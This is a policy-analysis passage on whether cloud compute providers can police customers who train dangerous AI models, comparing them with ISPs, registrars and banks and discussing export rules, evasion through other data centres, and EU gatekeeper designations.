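Rental income also gives an independent provider a reason not to look closely at its customers. At $2 per chip per hour, 32,000 chips bring in about $138 million over 90 days. Some ISPs worried about losing customers who paid a tiny fraction of that. The November rule may overcome this reluctance in export cases, because a data centre that loses its chip supply loses future business from all its customers. No similar penalty yet applies to a provider that fails to notice that a customer from an unlisted country has built a dangerous model.

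Most large AI customers are lawful, as most ISP customers were. But an infection was evidence of a specific problem that the customer usually wanted fixed, while a large training run is not evidence of wrongdoing. A provider that treated large runs as suspect would mostly interrupt legitimate work, and some of its customers run services that millions of people use. Because there are few very large customers, staff could talk to each of them before doing anything drastic, though a threshold as low as 750 chips would require many more staff.

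Timing is perhaps the biggest difference. Registrars and banks can interrupt a crime in progress, but a compute provider may not be able to, because training can finish months before anybody uses the model to cause harm. By then the customer may have moved the weights to another provider or published them. The provider's records could help investigators find the developer, but cutting off access to the original chips would not remove copies that thousands of people had already downloaded.

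The November rule reaches data centres in other countries, which makes it harder to evade than the .cn restrictions, which spammers evaded by moving to .ru. But a Chinese developer could still divide its work among unconnected data centres, use smuggled chips or turn to the domestic chip industry that China is building. These options are more practical for projects that need less compute.

Competition policy could make switching easier as well. The News International reported in December 2026 that the EU had designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, a law that restrains dominant platforms. If this makes changing providers cheaper for honest customers, it will also make it cheaper for customers a provider has removed. The effect would probably be small for a customer with 32,000 chips, whose main problem is finding that many elsewhere.
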